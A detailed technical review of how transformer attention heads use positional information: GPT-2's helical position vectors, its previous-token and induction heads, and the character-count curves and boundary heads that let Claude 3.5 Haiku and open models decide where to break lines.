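The ramp seems to determine most of the attention pattern. When the researchers added the two terms and applied the softmax, the weight was concentrated on nearby tokens and the wave had almost disappeared. For a query at position 500, the wave in head 1 stays roughly between −40 and 0. GPT-2 divides scores by 8, so the wave can change the final score by only about 5 across hundreds of positions. If it were a single wave with the assumed two turns, it could favour a region of the text but not a particular token, because even at its steepest the scores of adjacent tokens would differ by only about 0.03, which gives one of them 3 percent more weight than the other.

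Another plot from Kamoda and colleagues is consistent with such a coarse reading. The positional wave in head 0 is almost identical for queries at positions 1,019 to 1,022, so moving the query by one token makes little difference. At position 1,023, the last one, the wave is flat and close to zero, which they also attribute to a lack of training.

A coarse preference for nearby tokens can still be useful if the head also selects tokens by content. Head 7 helps join the pieces of words that the tokenizer split. When the current token is "iens", the two tokens with the highest content scores in a vocabulary of 50,257 are " sap" and "Al", which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The head doesn't need to locate offset 1 exactly, because it only has to attend more to a nearby " sap" than to a distant one.

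To check the calculation, the researchers recorded attention from position 500 in ordinary web text. Head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, much as the positional terms predicted. Head 1 didn't follow the prediction, because its content term strongly favours copies of the current token. The researchers also removed each term in turn. Removing the products of one token's content with the other's position changed the attention weights relatively little, so position and content mostly contribute separately in this layer.

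### Do the scores depend on offset alone?

The ramp in GPT-2's first layer is close to a distance penalty. Its slope is the same for every query, so it would be an exact distance penalty if it were perfectly straight and $\sigma_j$ were constant. The plots show the wave's shape at a few query positions, but not how consistently it moves with the query. To measure a head's offset dependence directly, one could fit its table of positional scores with one number per offset and one number per query, since the softmax cancels anything that depends only on the query. The degree of offset dependence would be the share of the variation between keys that the fit explains.

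*The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021) finds strong evidence of such dependence in other models with learned position vectors, such as BERT, both in the vectors and in their effect on attention. The dependence increases during training, and models with more of it tend to perform better, though it may not be the cause. The result may not carry over to GPT-2, because BERT has no causal mask. Without one, a ramp or a tangent reading would send attention towards later tokens instead of nearby ones, so BERT's heads benefit more from scores that peak at a fixed offset.

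GPT-2 has at least one strong exception to offset dependence, the first token. Its position vector has exceptionally high variance, so dividing by $\sigma_j$ has an unusual effect on its score. In the first layer, the division brings its negative positional score close to zero, above the scores of many other keys. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this lets the first token act as an attention sink, a token that absorbs a head's surplus attention. As the text gets longer, the ramp can raise the scores of nearby tokens above the first token's.

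Later layers also single out the first position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compares the query bias with the part of each key that comes from position, across all heads in layers 4 to 11. The bias and this part of the key point in similar directions for the first position and in roughly opposite directions for the others. The bias therefore raises the first token's attention score wherever the query is, which makes this a preference for an absolute position.

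Even so, GPT-2's top prediction stays the same when the absolute position of a short prompt shifts moderately. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tests this by shifting the positions of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and recording the next-token probabilities. GPT-2 is less robust to these shifts than RoPE models are. The test covers only three sentences, and the top prediction can stay the same even when attention changes considerably, so the result puts only a loose limit on how much individual heads depend on absolute position.

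## How do GPT-2's previous-token heads find the previous token?

GPT-2's helix turns so slowly that it barely separates adjacent tokens, yet some heads attend very precisely to the previous token. Yedidia, who had described the helix in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, proposed an explanation in a second blog post in August 2023. In that account, early heads give higher scores to later tokens, the causal mask removes the tokens after the query, and a separate effect lowers the current token's score, so the previous token scores highest. A head in a later layer then combines the results from several early heads.

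The evidence comes from one author's work on the smallest GPT-2, which used few prompts and was not peer reviewed. Much of it is plots of attention patterns before and after a change, without a measurement of how much they differ. No one seems to have repeated the main experiments, although later studies are relevant to parts of the explanation.

### Which heads attend to the previous token?

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In the usual notation, L2H2 is head 2 in layer 2. Both counts start from 0, so layer 2 is the third layer.

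Yedidia ran a set of prompts through the model and averaged each head's attention weights at each offset. In 69 of the 144 heads, offset 1 had the highest average. This criterion is loose because the highest average can still be small. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports that heads in layers 3 to 10, by this count, put an average of 56 percent of their attention on the first token. That token is at a different offset from each query, so this attention has little effect on the average at any one nearby offset.

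To find the clearest cases, Yedidia divided the second-highest average by the highest:

| Head | Second-highest average divided by highest |
|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.01 |
| L5H6 | 0.18 |
| L2H2 and L3H3 | 0.33 |
| L6H8, L7H0, L2H4 and L1H0 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| L3H7, L8H7 and L3H2 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

Yedidia takes a ratio of 0.33 to mean that the previous token gets about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, and a ratio of 0.01 to mean that it gets about 100 times as much. The ratio compares only two offsets, but these figures are right if attention falls by the same factor with each step back and the head ignores the current token. If each token gets a third as much attention as the one after it, the previous token gets two-thirds of the total. Any attention to the first token would reduce that share.

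### Giving neighbouring tokens the same position

GPT-2's previous-token heads don't seem to find the previous token by looking up exact positions on the helix. Yedidia replaced every group of 5 consecutive position vectors with their average, then did the same with groups of 10 and 20. Heads that relied on exact positions should fail when neighbouring tokens have the same position vector, but GPT-2's output hardly changed. It began to get worse only with groups of around 50 or 100.

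If the helix makes two turns over the 1,024 positions, a group of 10 covers about 6 degrees of the circle and a group of 100 about 70 degrees. Small groups therefore keep the curve's overall shape but remove all differences between the positions inside each group.

One test prompt contained more than ten requests to repeat a string exactly, with the correct reply after every request except the last. GPT-2 predicted "apple" as the next word with a probability above 99 percent when the final string was "apple orange", and "orange" with a similar probability when it was "orange apple". Both results held with the averaged vectors, even though two adjacent words usually share a vector when the groups contain 10 positions. The model therefore had another source of information about the words' order.

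The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 also looked nearly the same after averaging. A head that depended only on the input position vectors would give equal positional scores to every token in a group, so it couldn't single out the previous token.

The result doesn't extend to every head. Yedidia plotted all 144 heads at a reader's request and noted, after a quick look, that averaging seemed to matter for L0H4 and L0H7. First-layer heads have no attention layer before them, so they are the most likely to depend on the input vectors. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a later analysis of the same model, finds sharply local attention in three first-layer heads, L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7. L0H7 is the head that Kamoda and colleagues found to attend mostly to the nearest tokens.

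Some attention heads can find the previous token in the first layer. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes one such head in a two-layer model that has attention heads but no feed-forward networks. Its attention pattern is an average over random tokens, so meaningful word order can't explain it. A transformer can therefore find the previous token without the multi-layer process that Yedidia proposes for GPT-2.

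### How earlier attention can restore the missing detail

The causal mask gives GPT-2 another source of position information, as it does in NoPE models. Yedidia suggests that some early heads attend about equally to all the tokens they can see, and that their outputs contain enough position information for later heads to use.

*Positional kernels of attention heads*, the other analysis of GPT-2, found suitable heads. It reports that L0H5 and L0H11 spread their attention almost uniformly, and that many heads in layer 1 have broad patterns that depend little on content. To separate position from content, the analysis averaged the keys at each position over about 500 texts and calculated the attention those average keys would receive.

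Simple arithmetic shows why uniform attention can restore differences that averaging has removed. Write $\bar p_j$ for the averaged position vector at position $j$, counting from 1. Leaving aside normalization and the head's value and output matrices, a uniform head at position $i$ returns

$$m_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} \bar p_j, \qquad m_i - m_{i-1} = \frac{\bar p_i - m_{i-1}}{i}$$

Two adjacent tokens in the same group have the same $\bar p$, but after the first group their running averages differ, because the later token's average includes one more vector. With two turns of the helix, the running average moves about half of an ordinary helix step per token near position 50 and about a sixth near position 500. The signal weakens as the text gets longer, but the head's output matrix can amplify it. In ordinary text the average also includes token content, so the head would have to copy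 mainly the directions that carry position.

Yedidia next tested whether L4H11 depends on attention in earlier layers. This test left the input position vectors intact but stopped the heads in layers 0 to 3 from attending to the previous token at every fifth position. The change visibly disrupted L4H11's attention pattern.

The experiment shows that L4H11 needs earlier heads to attend to the previous token, but it removes two kinds of information at once. Broad heads lose one token from their running average, and early previous-token heads lose the token they mainly copy from. Either loss could have caused the disruption. Blocking only the broad heads in layers 0 and 1 would better test whether they supply the position information.

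### The position curve in later layers

By layer 2, the residual stream contains the outputs of two layers as well as the original position vectors. Yedidia uses the term extended positional embedding for the part of the residual stream at a given layer that depends on a token's position. To measure it, Yedidia filled a text with 1,024 copies of one token, such as " hello", and subtracted the average over all positions:

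$$e_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{m=1}^{1024} x_m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ just before layer $\ell$. Every position has the same token, so any differences between positions must come from the position vectors and the causal mask. The choice of repeated token made almost no difference. Before layer 0, the formula gives GPT-2's input position vectors minus their average.

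The extended embeddings at layer 2 also form a helix. Yedidia found canonical angles of 8, 9 and 10 degrees between the three-dimensional subspace that contains most of this helix and the corresponding subspace for the input vectors. The first canonical angle is between the best-matching pair of directions, one from each subspace, and each later angle is between the best-matching pair at right angles to the earlier ones. All three angles would be zero if the subspaces were identical, and would typically be above 80 degrees for two random three-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. The two helices follow clearly different paths through this nearly shared subspace, so using the input helix to read positions at layer 2 would give wrong answers.

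Song and Zhong compared complete residual-stream vectors, which didn't settle whether GPT-2 carries its position curve forward or rebuilds it. Yedidia compared only the parts that depend on position and found much more continuity. The model changes the curve but keeps it in almost the same subspace.

The curve also appears in texts that aren't just one token repeated 1,024 times. Song and Zhong found the spiral in ordinary texts, and it persisted when the texts consisted of random tokens. Yedidia also observed that the extended embeddings have about a third as many coordinates far from zero as the input vectors do, but had no explanation for this.

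*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* provides independent evidence that later layers use a transformed position signal. It defines an "effective positional encoding" as the input position vector plus the first feed-forward network's output from that vector alone. In 300 texts of 40 tokens each, swapping this signal between the first two positions cut attention to the first token from 56 percent to 3.5 percent. Swapping only the raw position vectors at the same point left it at 55.7 percent.

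That study concerns attention to the first token and credits the feed-forward network instead of uniform attention. The feed-forward network alone can't explain why GPT-2 tolerates averaged position vectors, because it processes each token separately and so can't turn identical position vectors into different position signals. Attention must create the difference, although the feed-forward network may then reshape or enlarge it. One could check this by averaging the input vectors, running the repeated-token text again, and testing whether the positions within each group still differ at layer 2.

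### How the early heads single out the previous token

A head calculates scores for all pairs of tokens before the mask removes those in which the key comes after the query. In Yedidia's plots of the unmasked scores for L2H2, scores near the query rise with the key's position and continue to rise beyond the query. Without the mask, future tokens would therefore get the most attention.

Yedidia's explanation is that the head's query points along the tangent to the extended helix, which separates neighbouring positions much better than pointing at the target does. Because of the mask, a head that generally favours later tokens ends up favouring recent ones. Yedidia adds that the larger separation matters because token content leaks into the directions that carry position.

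The current token is the last one the mask leaves visible, so the rising scores alone would make L2H2 a diagonal head. But the score drops sharply at offset 0, which appears as a dark line in the head's score plot. Yedidia calls this "negative self-attention" and attributes it to content. The head lowers the score of any key whose token matches the query's token, which always includes the current token.

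An example with invented scores shows how the parts combine. Suppose that the score rises by 1.1 with each later token, which triples the weight, and that a match with the current token lowers it by 3.3. In a long text, the attention weights are:

| Offset | Rising scores and mask | With matching tokens suppressed | Suppression when the previous token is the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 7% | 17% |
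| 1 | 22% | 62% | 6% |
| 2 | 7% | 21% | 51% |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 3% | 9% |

When the current token's score is suppressed, offset 2 gets a third as much weight as offset 1, which matches the ratio of 0.33 that Yedidia measured for L2H2. The suppression only has to lower the current token's score well below the previous token's, and any further reduction makes little difference.

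The last column shows that if the current and previous tokens are the same, the head suppresses both and attends mostly to the token before them. Yedidia saw previous-token attention fail where a token occurred twice in a row, which supports the idea that the suppression depends on content. A head that lowered the score of offset 0 because of its position would still attend to the previous token when the two matched.

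A text made of one repeated token would be a stronger test. Every key would match the query, so the suppression would lower all the scores equally and have no effect after the softmax. L2H2 should then attend mostly to the current token. Yedidia used such texts to measure the extended embeddings but didn't report L2H2's attention on them.

Song and Zhong found that in more than 43 percent of GPT-2's heads, the part of the score that comes only from position is highest at the current token for most queries. This needn't conflict with the dark line, because their method averages over texts, so suppression that depends on matching content doesn't appear in the positional part. The remaining scores would rise up to the current token, as Yedidia's explanation requires. Heads that point at offset 0 would give the same result, so the finding is compatible with Yedidia's explanation but doesn't confirm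 it.

The evidence is stronger for rising scores than for a reading along the tangent, because a ramp like the one Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer would also give later tokens higher scores. One could distinguish a ramp from a tangent reading in L2H2 by putting the extended embeddings through its query-key map and separating the part that rotates with the query from the part that stays constant.

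Yedidia reports the same dark line in five other early heads (L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7). Most of these are in layers 2 and 3, where *Positional kernels of attention heads* also found many heads with local patterns. This supports Yedidia's choice of layers, but *Positional kernels* used averaged keys, which wouldn't show whether the heads suppress matching tokens. It also treats its results beyond the first layer as approximate, because position signals there can depend on the text, for example on which sentence a token is in.

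### How L4H11 combines the early signals

L4H11's score pattern has a bright line at offset 1, so the head raises the previous token's score directly. It lacks the dark line at offset 0 that the early heads have.

Yedidia argues that a head can't find the previous token by comparing tokens alone. It can raise or lower the score of tokens that match the current one, but nothing in an unprocessed token identifies it as the previous one. The previous-token head L4H11 must therefore use information that earlier heads have written into the residual stream. A head could use the helix to locate the previous token, but the helix turns too slowly from one position to the next for this to be practical. RoPE avoids this problem, so Gemma 7B can have a previous-token head in its first layer.

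To test the explanation, Yedidia averaged the extended embeddings in groups of 10 at two points in the model. Averaging just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's attention pattern, but averaging just before L4H11 caused little damage. The earlier averaging experiment had spared L2H2 because it changed only the input vectors, and the first two layers could restore the differences before L2H2 used them.

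This is the best evidence that L4H11 works differently from the early heads. The early heads have already run by the time the change takes effect, so any record they made of the previous token is still there. The change affects only what L4H11 can get from the position curve. Yedidia's evidence is again a comparison of plots, so it doesn't measure how much each of the six early heads contributes.

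The post doesn't explain how L4H11 uses the record, but matching by content would work. If an early head attends as in the middle column of the table above and copies the tokens' content, the residual stream at the current token will contain a mixture of 62 percent of the previous token's content and 21 percent of the content of the token before that. If L4H11 compares this mixture with each key's own content, the previous token matches best. For unrelated tokens with vectors of equal length, a gain of about 11 would turn the difference into a weight ratio of 100 to 1, close to L4H11's measured ratio. Selecting a single token by its position on the helix would take a gain in the thousands, even for a much weaker preference.

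Matching by content would also explain why L4H11 has difficulty with repeated tokens, since the early heads would have copied the wrong content. But if the previous token also occurred earlier in the text, both copies would match, so L4H11 would need at least a rough preference for nearby tokens. It could still get this from position vectors averaged in groups of 10. Prompts in which the previous token has occurred before, at various distances, would test this.

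### Does the model use L4H11 to copy text?

A previous-token head is useful for induction, in which a later head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Yedidia tested L4H11's role in induction with another string-copying prompt, this time using "ninja turtle pirate". After repeating "ninja", the model predicted "turtle" with 99 percent probability.

Yedidia then doubled L4H11's output and changed its attention so that "pirate", instead of "turtle", would carry the record that "ninja" came before it. The model now predicted "pirate" with 65 percent probability and "turtle" with 26 percent. An induction head should predict "pirate" from the altered record.

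Without the doubling, the change made little difference. Yedidia suspects that later heads still received correct information from the other previous-token heads and that L4H11 had to be amplified to outweigh them. The experiment therefore shows that L4H11's output can redirect copying in this prompt, but not that the model normally depends on it. Doubling the output without changing the attention would have been a useful control, because an unusually large output could disturb later layers in other ways.

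*Talking Heads* (2024) also connects L4H11 with induction, treating it as the previous-token head that supplies keys to L5H5, an induction head in the next layer. The pair comes from the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traces how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. These papers support L4H11's role in copying, but not Yedidia's explanation of how it finds the previous token.

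Several heads can also do the copying at the next stage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10 as GPT-2's five strongest induction heads. Disabling the top five induction heads in each of four models with learned position vectors removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the improvement that repetition normally brings to their predictions. The larger GPT-2 models lost the least. Because disabling five induction heads didn't end copying, it isn't surprising that altering one previous-token head had so little effect.

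Removing previous-token heads in groups has a much clearer effect in other models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports how often three models predicted the right token in an artificial induction task:

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
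| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The models were poor at the task to begin with, and removing random heads did nearly as much damage in OLMoE, so the clearest evidence comes from Pythia. Researchers could run a similar experiment in GPT-2 by removing L4H11 and the six early heads, first separately and then together. If L4H11 mainly combines the early heads' signals, removing those heads should ruin its attention to the previous token, while removing L4H11 should leave the early heads' attention unchanged.

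## Do heads also rotate curved representations that a model builds for itself?

GPT-2's input includes a position curve. A model can also build a curve for a quantity that its input doesn't supply, and some heads align two such curves at a specific shift. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-documented example, studying how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum width.

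Source code, emails and court rulings often have such a width, but tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. In one test prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would add ten more, including a space and a full stop. Haiku correctly starts a new line. To do so, it needs the number of characters since the last line break, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the word it would otherwise write.

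### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged Haiku's residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors, and ran PCA on them. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance. The vectors form a curve that resembles a helix in the first three directions and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

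Ten sparse features cover the same curve. A sparse feature is a direction that a separately trained network, called a dictionary, finds in a model's activations. Only a few features are active on any one token. Each of the ten responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap so that two features are active at most counts. The active features and their strengths therefore give a token's approximate place on the curve. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the representation is less precise late in a long line.

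A single direction contains a good estimate of the count. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve would still help the model. First, fitting 150 distinguishable values on a straight line requires either very long vectors or very small gaps between values. Second, rotation can't match the points on one line with points a fixed offset away on another. A dot product between two numbers on a line just multiplies them, so it has no peak at a particular difference. The same limitation rules out a straight line for GPT-2's position vectors.

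The shape of the curve is weak evidence by itself, because PCA can produce waves from any smooth sequence. The similarity between the average vectors falls below zero as their counts move apart, then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and they reproduced it by taking vectors that resemble only their neighbours and compressing them into five dimensions. Ringing may therefore reflect a shortage of dimensions rather than a need for rotation.

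Interventions show that Haiku uses these directions. When the researchers deleted them from one early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. As a comparison, they also deleted random directions. In the "aluminum" prompt, they then subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for a different count, at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Making this edit only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

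### How boundary heads line up two curves

Haiku stores the width of each line at the newline token that ends it, and these widths form a second curve. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this curve with the one for character count. The query contains the character count from the current token, and the key contains the line width from an earlier newline.

To see how a boundary head compares counts with widths, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) trained one probe for each count and one for each width, then passed the count probes through the head's query matrix and the width probes through its key matrix. According to the archival version of the paper, each count in the residual stream is most similar to the equal width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the head's matrices are applied, the highest similarity is close to 1, and each count best matches a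 width slightly larger than itself. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

An idealized version makes the shift explicit. Suppose both curves consist of circles, where circle $n$ turns by $\nu_n$ radians per character, and the query-key map rotates each circle by $\nu_n\varepsilon$. The score between a token with count $i$ and a newline with width $k$ is then

$$\sum_n g_n \cos\big(\nu_n(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

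where $g_n$ is the weight of circle $n$. The difference $k - i$ is the number of characters left in the line, so the score peaks when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line's width. One head can therefore detect the approaching end of lines of any length.

No linear map slides each point along to the next on a curve that bends arbitrarily. Gurnee and colleagues found that waves explain at most 10 percent less of the variance in Haiku's count curve than the same number of principal components, so the wave idealization is close, though it leaves out the widening ranges at high counts.

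Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, at several layers, and each head in a set has a different shift. In the set that the researchers examined most closely, the heads' outputs change most over different ranges:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Head 0 gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, as we'd expect from a wave that peaks between those values. Such a wave has the same height on both sides of its peak and hardly changes near the top, which makes nearby values hard to tell apart. A head that points at its target on GPT-2's slow helix has the same difficulty. Haiku overcomes it by adding the outputs of several heads with different shifts. Heads 1 and 2, for example, change most where head 0 is nearly flat.

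The combined output follows a curve in two dimensions, which capture 92 percent of the variance across different numbers of remaining characters. As before, deleting these dimensions increased the loss mainly at line breaks. Substituting in the average vector for a different number of remaining characters changed Haiku's prediction in the "aluminum" prompt.

Later layers compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Near the end of the model, the two quantities vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the error comes from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

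### How close is this to a rotary plane?

The idealized score has the same form as RoPE's. Both are sums of waves in a difference between two quantities, and in both the learned weights determine where the waves peak. The rest of the mechanism differs:

| | Rotary plane | Boundary head |
|---|---|---|
| Difference that the score depends on | Tokens between query and key | Characters left in the line |
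| What places vectors at different angles | A fixed rotation inside the head | The outputs of earlier layers |
| What sets the speed of rotation | The designers' choice of frequencies | Training |
| Where the angle is stored | Only in queries and keys | In the residual stream |
| Precision | Exact | Within about 5 characters after layer 1 |

A boundary head is also a symbolic head, as Urrutia and colleagues define the term. It computes a distance by comparing contents, so its idealized score depends on the width stored at the newline, not on where the newline is. If the newline moved ten tokens further back and the two stored numbers stayed the same, the score wouldn't change.

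Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are closed, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its position scheme. Gurnee and colleagues don't name one either, so we can't assume their results describe a RoPE model. Several first-layer heads attend to the latest newline and not to earlier ones, but a first-layer head without position encoding (NoPE) has to give identical tokens equal weights. Haiku must therefore have an explicit position signal there or a limited attention window that hides the earlier newlines. RoPE, ALiBi or learned position vectors would each be enough to explain this behavior.

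If a model does use RoPE, its rotation applies in addition to the learned alignment. Gurnee and colleagues report an average of 4.5 characters per token, so a line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens. Over that distance, the fastest rotary plane makes more than five turns, which would disrupt a match between count and width, while a plane with a period of 10,000 tokens turns by only about one degree. A boundary head in a RoPE model would therefore have to keep its two curves mainly in slow planes, as retrieval heads do with the content they match.

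### Do open models build the same curve?

Several groups looked for the same representations in open models in 2026. Their results, reported in a blog post, preprints and a workshop paper, are preliminary, and most concern the curve rather than the heads that read it.

The widest comparison is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), in which Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They trained linear probes to predict the character count at each layer, then ran PCA on the average vectors at the layer where the probe did best:

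| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

As in Haiku, the average vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses RoPE, follow a smooth path in order of character count, and sparse features respond to limited ranges of counts along it. The probes are less accurate than in Haiku and do best in later layers, and three components account for nearly all the variance instead of six. The numbers of components aren't strictly comparable, because Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths and Sinii and Balagansky used one.

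GPT-2 has the weakest count signal, even though its position vectors form a helix. The GPT-2 models predicted only 12 to 20 percent of the line breaks correctly. GPT-2 XL, the largest of them, reached 20 percent, while the much smaller Pythia-410m reached 64 percent. Sinii and Balagansky think training data explains more of the difference than size does. A curve for token position evidently doesn't give a model a good curve for character count, which it has to build from the lengths of the tokens.

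Their evidence for a rotation is less convincing. In the plane of the first two components, the angle of Llama's average vectors grows at 99 percent of steps, by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, for a total of about 290 degrees over the line. The random walk discussed earlier contains no rotation but gives a similar result. Its first two components turn through about 230 degrees around the origin without ever reversing. T-Tech also fits a period of about 155 characters for Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, close to the line width of 150. The same fit to the random walk over 150 steps gives a period of about 180. Repeating the analysis with lines of 75 and 300 characters would show whether the period is a property of the model or just depends on the range of counts the researchers chose.

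*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. It also finds the clearest count signal at layer 5, where three components explain 96.8 percent of the variance. Two of these trace a circle as the count rises, and the third increases almost steadily. Deleting all three components greatly increased the model's line-breaking errors, while deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

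Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to move the layer 5 vectors towards an ideal helix, without training on the model's predictions. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error only fell to 12.9 characters. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes caused by the training, so the experiment doesn't show that a cleaner helix alone makes line breaks more accurate.

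The closest match for the boundary heads is a set of three heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found using a different task in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words that ended in a given word. The three heads read the target length from the prompt. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, so together they track how much of the sentence remains.

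The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third should end. The model stores the length in its activations at the character that closes each string. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

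The keys at these closing characters lie on a curve ordered by string length, and the queries inside the third string lie on a similar curve ordered by position. The two curves align so that a key for length 20, for example, best matches a query around position 20. Llama shares keys within groups of heads, and these three heads use the same keys, so any difference in their preferred distances must come from their queries. Dunefsky and colleagues consider this the same geometry as in Haiku. The alignment is good evidence that a RoPE model can learn to align two curves of its own, but RoPE also rotates these queries and keys, and a complete account would have to separate the effect of that rotation from the learned alignment.

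Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for twisting heads in Qwen3-4B and two Gemma 2 models, using tasks such as tracking the indentation of code. Their twist score compares the distances between average vectors before and after a head applies its query matrix, and is zero if the two sets are perfectly correlated. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models.

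A pure rotation would score zero because it preserves every distance, so a high score doesn't indicate the kind of twist that Gurnee and colleagues found. The measure also leaves out the keys, so there is no second curve to align. Bassi and Tomar suggest that RoPE may explain Qwen's higher scores, but Gemma 2 uses RoPE too.

### Does the causal mask supply position in rotary models?

RoPE doesn't write position into the residual stream, yet Llama's residual stream contains a character count. Llama's heads must have put the count there, and they could have used the causal mask, RoPE's rotations or both.

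Haiku's first layer shows how attention can produce a count. In a simplified model from Gurnee and colleagues, a head gives each token since the last newline a fixed weight $\alpha$ and leaves the rest of its attention on the newline. The newline's output is zero, and every other token's output is a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to the token's number of characters $\ell_t$. After $j$ tokens, the head writes

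$$\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{j} \ell_t$$

along that direction, which is the character count multiplied by $\alpha$. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so the head can count at most $1/\alpha$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it would stop working after 20 tokens, and longer lines need more heads.

Haiku's actual heads each cover a different part of the line. One attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. While it attends to the newline, its output indicates a count of 5 to 20. Afterward, its output indicates about 40, adjusted for long or short tokens. Other heads switch at different distances from the newline, so although each head's output moves along a nearly straight line, their sum curves. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Attention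 affects the count about four times as much as the feed-forward parts.

Diverting these heads' attention also disrupts the model's line-break predictions. Some of the heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list code changes. Inserting it in the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Across 180 two-character insertions, those that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to change the prediction more.

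The causal mask sets the end of this count by hiding every token after the current one, but it can't set the start. A head that counts from the last newline has to exclude earlier lines, and in the first layer it can't distinguish one newline from another without an explicit position signal. In a RoPE model, the rotations could provide that signal by making attention scores depend on distance. The mask alone is enough only for counting from the start of the text, and RoPE models could also count this way.

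The line-breaking experiments don't separate the two sources, and the earlier evidence that the mask alone can convey position comes from NoPE models. So we know that rotary models build position signals in the residual stream, but not how much of the signal comes from the mask. Repeating a single token, which revealed GPT-2's extended position curve, wouldn't help without a distinct first token. RoPE changes only the attention weights, and any weighted average of identical value vectors is the same.

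The test becomes informative when the first token is distinct. A researcher could give every token the same position number, which would cancel RoPE's rotations in every score but keep the mask. Any position curve that remained would come from the mask. The opposite test would keep the rotations but let each token attend only to the first token and a fixed number of recent ones. Later tokens would then all attend to the same number of tokens, so any differences between them would come from the rotations. Both changes would take a trained model outside its usual conditions, so applying them only to the first layer and measuring the residual stream immediately after it would be safer.
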